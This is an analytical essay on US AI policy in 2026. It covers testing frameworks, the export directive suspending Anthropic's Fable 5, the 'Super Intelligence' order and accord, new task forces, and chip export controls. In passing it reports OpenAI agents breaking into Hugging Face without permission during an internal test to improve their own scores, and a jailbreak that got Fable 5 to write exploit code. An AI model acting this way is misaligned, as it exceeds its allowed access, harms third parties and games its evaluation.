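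More than ten companies sent representatives to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were jointly leading the work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public on 10 September, nine days after OpenAI's Critical rating. Because the threshold is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra was a covered frontier model.

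At the August meeting, Trump advisers told companies that for now the government would not ask for these tests on open-weight models. The exemption suits the administration's policy of spreading American open models around the world, but it is hard to defend on security grounds because these are the models for which testing before release matters most. A company can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a dangerous use for it, as Anthropic had just shown, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

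### What the government tested, and who had access

CAISI did most of the publicly known testing. In May it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It already had arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that CAISI had by then carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the model's public release. CAISI did not say which models it had tested or what it had negotiated with the companies.

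These agreements were still voluntary, like those the AI Safety Institute had made in 2024, and CAISI could not require a company to fix any problem it found. But coverage had improved a good deal, and five of the largest American developers now let the government examine their models.

The NSA's role is harder to assess because even the benchmarks are secret, so the public cannot compare its findings with CAISI's. Classified tests have some advantages, since published questions about hacking could end up in training data or help attackers. But they also prevent anyone outside the government from noticing if the threshold is too high.

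As far as the public record shows, mainly companies had access to the restricted models. Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the roughly 200 firms that had Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defenders. Federal agencies seem to have had less access. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it told the national security agencies to arrange with companies to give agency staff wide access to the best models. The order of 2 June had included a similar request for civilian agencies. Officials would not have needed either instruction if they already had the models they wanted. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk in March.

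### Did the government cause the Fable 5 suspension?

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Anthropic received a directive suspending access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

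The department used its power over exports. American export rules treat giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The directive therefore let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

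The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

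Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If that is right, the directive denied foreigners an ability they could already get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its side. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

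On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised to give the government more access, before release, to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide computing power, staff to help the testers and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

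On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Officials worried about foreigners using the model would hardly have accepted that. They more likely wanted the jailbreak fixed, and export law was the quickest way to stop a release already under way.

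The June order disclaimed any power to license or preclear models, but only within its own section on frontier models, and it left other legal powers intact. Ten days later Commerce used one of those powers, with the same effect as licensing or preclearance. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as an official would describe granting a permit.

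In late June, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, and planned a wider release in the following weeks. The administration had asked for the restriction but had not issued a directive. According to 高, officials decided on access customer by customer. By the end of the month, officials were choosing which companies could use the best models first, although the White House had said in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

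OpenAI's compliance is understandable, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials see a security risk. Her description fits what happened in June better than the order's text does. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to write it into law, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

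### Hugging Face and the inquiries

The new arrangements were poorly suited to the Hugging Face break-in. The framework, as the June order describes it, lets officials examine a model before its developer releases it to partners, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests, when no release was involved. The order's section on crime mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", but the main federal hacking law requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. That law was written for people who use a computer to break in, and is hard to apply when nobody told the agents to do so.

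The most detailed public accounts of the attack came from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. None of them is a public authority, and no federal body had the job of investigating AI incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes, with or without the airline's consent. OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Companies later agreed, in the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September, to make sure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes.

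Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards officials were using to evaluate models and to question the basis for the export controls on Anthropic. They wanted clear rules in law instead of improvised directives that kept changing. In early September, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican whose 2025 bill had raised nationalisation as an option, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. A Senate inquiry can obtain documents and embarrass executives, but it cannot order a company to change how it tests its agents.

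The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power over companies, but can use it only on narrower grounds. It enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a developer had misled customers about the safety of its products. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

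### A cybersecurity problem above all

Officials mostly treated these events as a cybersecurity problem. The June order gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, measured models by their hacking ability and set up a system for fixing software. The logic resembled that of the 2025 Action Plan, which expected adversaries to have similar abilities soon. Defenders would get the new models first and use them to find and patch vulnerabilities, so the easy targets would be gone by the time attackers caught up. A month's head start is useful for that purpose, but it would mean little to an official who expected the first owner of AGI to dominate everyone else.

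Consumer protection was a minor part of the response. Only the FTC's inquiry clearly concerned it, and the agency had no public role in the June order or the Fable 5 suspension.

The main evidence that officials saw something larger is the Fable 5 directive. Commerce barred all foreigners, including allies, from using the model, which disrupted a company worth more than $900 billion that had filed to go public only weeks before. Wingrove and Metz call it the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point. After complaining about regulation for eighteen months, the administration was now willing to accept real economic disruption. But it restored access worldwide once Anthropic had improved a filter. A government that believed it was holding a decisive strategic asset would have asked whether foreigners should have the model at all, and would have worried at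 least as much about someone stealing the weights. NSPM-11 did direct agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, but, as under Biden, they only offered help, through information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had also cooperated, without permission, on an attack to improve their own test scores. Patching does not address that behaviour. The June order does not cover what similar agents could do if they were better at research than at hacking, or what it would mean for China to have them first, so it falls below "mention" on the six-step scale.

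Yet for 18 days the government came close to the last step, control, which requires the legal power to refuse a release. Lutnick's department halted an Anthropic release, and the company complied with what it called a "legal directive" while disputing the reasons for it. Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court before the department lifted it, so no judge decided whether export law gives the government that power.

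## Did adopting the term "Super Intelligence" in late 2026 change policy?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers reserve that term for AI far more capable than the best humans, but the order applied it to exactly the systems previously called AI, so the new name does not show that the government had come to see the stakes as higher. Policy did change a little that autumn, but none of the changes depended on the name. Six companies promised to let outsiders audit their safety controls, the head of the intelligence agencies took over the coordination of AI policy, and the United States and China agreed to talk about AI incidents.

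### What Executive Order 14434 changed

Trump used the term at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, a week before he signed the order. He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the term at the Security Council the next day. Trump signed the order on the evening of 29 September, a few hours after nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch at the White House and discussed AI's risks.

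Under Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* has the full text. Trump's stated reasons are that AI systems now do far more than anyone envisioned when American scientists named the field seventy years ago, and that they amplify human ingenuity as well as imitate parts of it.

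The order's most important provision, its third section, gives "Super Intelligence" (SI) the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 until Congress or a president decides otherwise. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition, so the new term covers the same systems, including ones as simple as spam filters. Marine Corps guidance gives the term the same scope. The White House also applied it to America.gov, a website Trump launched the day he signed the Super Intelligence order, which uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services.

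Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders keep their wording. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, concludes that Trump changed the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. It predicts that the main problem will be confusion, because international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules still use "AI".

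The order could still have led to a change in the law. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a federal definition of SI for Congress to enact, and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. If Kratsios limited SI to systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, the law would for the first time contain a category close to AGI. If he simply renamed AI, the new definition would achieve nothing. But Trump asked for a definition that reflects the abilities of "today's frontier systems", so the likeliest result was perhaps a legal category for frontier models. The deadline was 28 November, and no draft seems to have become public by early December.

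Trump spent part of that Saturday complaining online that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises what public companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use the old term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could argue that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. Trump had already declared in October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy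 in language’*, but the new term had not caught on.

### A better image for AI

Trump's spoken explanations were mostly about how the technology sounds. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said on the morning of the signing. In Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he compares the old name to the phrase he uses to attack journalists. Bloomberg described the order as part of an attempt to repair AI's public image, which was poor. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

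Trump may well have picked the term "Super Intelligence" because it sounded impressive. If so, we can infer very little from his choice about whether he thought superintelligence was coming.

The change made "superintelligence" less useful as an official term for AI far beyond current systems. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had used the word in that sense in their proposed ban six days before the order. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they also envisaged a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Since the order, a federal official who writes "Super Intelligence" may mean an existing chatbot, so the phrase in a federal document is no longer evidence that the writer had AGI in mind. An intelligence analyst who wanted to warn the president that superintelligence in the older sense was close would have to use another term. The order itself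 falls below "mention", the first of the six steps, because Trump applied the new name to systems that already existed.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a two-page accord on the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, was not among them.

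The companies agreed that every developer of frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
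3. An external auditor or evaluator who makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the teams and auditors.

The first layer applies during training as well as after release. Unlike Trump's June order, it would therefore cover internal tests such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other people's systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

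The accord is weaker on theft. In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff. None of the four layers in the 2026 accord mentions model weights. A government that feared losing a decisive strategic asset to Chinese spies would probably have asked for that promise first.

Nobody can enforce the accord. It is neither a law nor a contract, it sets no penalties, and the auditors report to the company's board, not to any official. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can hire an evaluator it likes. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might conceivably treat a broken promise as deceiving customers, as it has done with companies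 that broke their own privacy policies, but the accord doesn't provide for that.

The accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it, according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the conservative Western Journal that quotes the text at length. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vice President JD Vance praising cooperation with AI companies as the alternative to regulating them.

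By December the companies had at least accepted deadlines. After they met with government representatives, the White House announced that they would have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the board committees would meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Officials were therefore following up on the promises, but nobody could yet know whether the auditors would find anything or whether the public would hear about it.

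### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton had held that post only since 3 August and is not a technologist. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he began his career with more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice. He then chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his cases included terrorism and espionage.

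The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. Kupor was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, the former AI czar who had mocked predictions of a rapid take-off, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

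The White House has said little about the Force's instructions, but reporters have described its charter. The Force is to examine the risks AI could pose to banks, power, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, and to consider biological threats. It has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do.

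The charter's most concrete idea is to have the Force consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office, and officials learned about the Hugging Face attack because the victim and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. A legal duty to report would need a basis in statute, though. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes the more modest task of seeing how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

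The Force first met in the week of 12 October. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three subjects. The first two, cybersecurity and biosecurity, had appeared in earlier orders. The third, "model control and accountability", sounds closer to the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, but it could equally mean deciding who is liable when a chatbot gives bad advice.

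Counting from the announcement, the Force's report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must report to Congress. The Force may address AGI, and its chairman is better placed than anyone to find out whether China has a secret programme. But the published accounts of its charter include no requirement to study when AGI might arrive or whether the first country to have it could dominate the others, so its task falls short of an AGI assessment. The Force also doesn't quite count as an office responsible for anticipating AGI. If AGI had taken the government by surprise in December 2026, senators would probably have called Clayton to explain, but he could have answered that nobody had assigned him to anticipate it.

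### The Justice Department and the Pentagon

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November, two days after the elections. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six functions. The task force will organise criminal and civil cases that involve AI, keep investigators from interfering with each other's work, recommend priorities and work with Clayton's group. It will also write guidance for prosecutors and absorb the AI task force that Attorney General Pam Bondi created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. Two senior department officials lead it, and the FBI and the National Security Division have seats.

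The memorandum contains the strongest language on protection in any of that autumn's documents. It states that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise", and it names foreign states first among those who might misuse the technology. It is useful for prosecutors to care about this, but it falls far short of guarding the laboratories, because prosecutors normally act after a crime and an indictment does not recover stolen weights. The task force is also meant to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

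At the Pentagon, the change was mostly in name. By late November the Chief Digital and AI Office, which buys and runs AI for the whole military, had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website had moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and follow a battle. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's head, Cameron Stanley, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", but also promised in his announcement that programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

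The public now knows less about the office than it did before. The new website lists only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. In June, the House Republican Pat Harrigan had wanted to assign a dedicated AGI unit to this office. The announcement would have been the obvious moment to create one, but it did not mention such a unit.

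### The dialogue with China

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. According to the American account reported in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), both sides had agreed to the term. But Beijing's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither seems to have published any result by early December.

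An incident channel could be useful whatever either side believes about AGI. If a company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a badly isolated test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, US officials would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it was not an attack. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but a standing channel was new. Kratsios had told the Security Council two days before the announcement that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold AI back, which suggests that the administration did not want the talks to lead to limits on development.

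### Only a new label?

The case for reading all this as a change of label is strong for the order and weaker for what followed.

| Under the new name | What existed before | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Legal meaning of SI | The 2020 statutory definition of AI | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Companies' promises to Biden in July 2023 | Audits of each company's controls, overseen by its board |
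| Super Intelligence Force | Sacks as AI czar, until he left by June 2026 | Cabinet-level members and a report with a deadline |
| Justice Department task force | A task force of January 2026 | Coordination of all AI cases across the department |
| Super Intelligence Office | The Chief Digital and AI Office | The name, the web address and a shorter list of leaders |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Talks in Geneva in May 2024 | A channel for incidents |

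Officials would very probably have done the same things without the order. Trump had promised an AI task force about a month before he announced the Force, the companies were negotiating over audits because of the summer's break-ins, and Trump met Xi before he signed anything. The new terminology gave these measures a common label, which may help the White House present them as a programme, but it did not add a power, a duty or a budget to any of them.

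Still, there was an ordinary bureaucratic improvement, which the odd name "Super Intelligence" makes easy to miss. Over the previous year, the Action Plan had asked agencies to do dozens of things and left nobody clearly in charge of frontier AI. Now one senior official had to produce one report by a known date.

### Did national security officials take charge?

The second reading, that the events of the autumn put AI under national security leadership, has more support. Under Biden, the Commerce Department led on frontier models. In 2025 the main figures were Sacks, an investor, and Kratsios, the science adviser. Since October 2026 the coordinator has been Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, the Washington Post reported that those agencies had wanted a larger role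 in evaluating advanced models.

Trump's June order on frontier models had already favoured the National Security Agency over the Commerce Department, and Clayton's appointment continued that shift.

However, two of the Force's three vice chairs deal with consumer protection and federal staffing, so its membership does not look like that of a war council. The study of risks went to a council of science advisers, not to an intelligence agency. Trump asked the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Clayton told interviewers that he expected the rules for AI to grow out of dialogue, and pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Both regulators supervise firms while leaving them in private hands. Trump may have chosen Clayton at least as much for his years at the SEC as for his few weeks in charge of the intelligence agencies.

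The second reading is right about who leads the Force but is less informative about the Force's role. The Force has no authority over developers, and its formal output is a set of recommendations. Intelligence chiefs also spend much of their time on hackers and drug traffickers, and this isn't taken as a sign that the government thinks either could decide the balance of power.

### What officials said about winning

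Some statements from 2026 sound as if the speaker saw AI as a decisive strategic asset. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high." The Pentagon's renamed office said its aim was "decisive military superiority".

Of the three, Clayton's remark comes closest to the idea, because it is about being first. But he had just taken the job when a newspaper quoted him, and he did not say first to what. Trump's sentence fits the view that AGI would settle the contest with China, but it fits the 2025 Action Plan equally well, in which the winner was the country with the largest market. Trump also liked to call the technology bigger than the industrial revolution and far bigger than the internet, but every large country eventually got both of those. The armed forces claim to seek "decisive military superiority" from many kinds of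 equipment, and the office that made the claim mainly supplies software for command and planning.

Trump also dismissed the dangers. Axios reported that in mid-September, after senior industry figures called for a slower pace, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reports that he repeated the point on the day of the accord. In December, iDNES.cz wrote that he did not share the fears of AI escaping human control.

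Trump's refusal to slow down is consistent with believing the stakes were high, since someone convinced that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest has a strong reason not to slow down. His dismissal of danger is harder to reconcile with that belief. A technology powerful enough to let one state overpower the others would also be dangerous if a spy copied it or if it stopped obeying its makers, and an official who believed in that power would be expected to worry about at least one of these risks. Vance had worried about spies in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Trump made enormous claims for the technology in public but showed very little concern about it, as people usually do when they want to sell something.

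A kinder interpretation is that Trump was reassuring the public about risks that his staff were studying, as presidents often do. The accord, the Force's charter and the channel to Beijing are all based on the assumption that AI systems can do serious harm, and Trump approved all three while saying that he saw no need for guardrails.

### The November elections

Voters did not become more favourable to AI after the name changed. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

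The result made the renaming less likely to become law, since Kratsios's definition must pass a Congress whose leaders have no reason to help Trump's brand. It also strengthened his critics. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, had asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan was soon reworking her bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California. According to Politico, the new version would require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

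That provision concerns the feedback loop that would make AGI decisive, which neither Trump's order nor the accord mentions. If the provision passed, companies would have to tell outsiders when their AI had begun doing their researchers' work, which is about the earliest warning a government could hope for.

Members of both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which started with more than two dozen members. It plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a congressional committee, it can't compel anyone to talk to it.

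Neither majority was large enough to override a veto, so a law Trump disliked would still need many Republican votes. The new Congress was to meet in January 2027, a few weeks before Clayton's report was due.

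## Did money, chips and control follow the words?

Trump could say that whoever wins AI wins without giving anything up. An official who believed this of AGI would have to make sacrifices for it, by spending public money on AGI, turning away Chinese buyers of American chips or making companies pay for security they would not choose themselves. By early December 2026 Washington had given up a lot of chip revenue, although it had also begun to let China buy better chips than Biden allowed. It had put almost no money into AGI, and developers still decided how well to guard their models. Its most bitter dispute with an AI company was about what the Pentagon could do with a finished product.

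### Public and private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them. The federal government does not publish a single total for AI, and agencies differ in what they count. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. Together these come to a little over 2 per cent of what the four companies planned. Even the $32 billion a year that the 2021 commission recommended would have been about 4 per cent.

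Much of the money on both sides has nothing to do with AGI. The companies' total includes ordinary cloud services, the servers that answer today's users and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, let the military use existing Claude models, and the Pentagon signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in June and July 2025. Officials would still buy these products if they decided AGI was not coming, so the contracts count as adoption. The Genesis Mission also counts as adoption, and its two funding announcements total less than the four companies planned to spend every eight hours.

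No public budget document sets aside money for training a frontier general-purpose model. Trump hosted OpenAI and its partners at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture of up to $500 billion, but the money was private.

The small federal share of AI spending is weak evidence that officials doubted AGI would matter, because investors in 2026 were competing to fund AI and federal money might only have replaced private money. Low federal spending is better evidence in areas where companies have little reason to spend, such as assessing China's progress or building a site that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. This work costs far less than a data centre, but Congress gave the Pentagon's AGI committee no budget of its own, and the Action Plan named no sum for research on controlling AI systems.

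### Chip controls up to the diffusion rule

The government accepted its largest costs in chip policy. Export rules issued in October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the Biden administration extended the rules to cover most of those too. The extended rules also barred exports to third countries if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China.

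In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule, which would require a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. About 18 close allies would still be able to buy them fairly freely, most other countries would face caps, and China would remain shut out. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

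The diffusion rule also covered model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes new controls on "closed" (unpublished) weights, and security obligations for approved data-centre operators that were to start in January 2026. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. For the first time, a company would have needed permission to send a frontier model's weights to much of the world. Of all the regulations in this period, the diffusion rule came closest to treating advanced AI as something a rival must not have, but it did not protect weights kept on poorly secured servers in the United States.

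Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to the original rule. BIS took eighteen months to replace it, and until then the provision on weights stayed in the regulations unenforced.

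Chinese companies meanwhile rented chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The ban on exports "for an entity" in China did not clearly cover rented chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy advanced chips, which according to Quartz (2026) had been required since 2023. The guidance concerned buying, so renting remained a way round the controls.

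### Selling the H200

In December 2025, after reaching an agreement with Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which China still could not buy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, made the change official. Officials would now review applications to export such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

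The permission barred exports that would reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and it capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips had to enter the country for testing, the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this arrangement.

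Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, argued that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months with a fuller version of this argument. He said that if Nvidia could not sell to China, Chinese chipmakers would take its customers and grow, and that the United States should want the world's AI systems to run on American technology. On this view, an older Nvidia chip is a good compromise because it is attractive enough to take sales from Huawei but not good enough for Chinese developers to match American ones.

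Democrats in Congress called the decision a huge mistake that would help China's army and economy. Their strongest evidence came from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Selling H200s eased that problem. The argument about customers also depends on Beijing letting its companies keep relying on Nvidia, but Chinese officials were already urging them to buy domestic chips.

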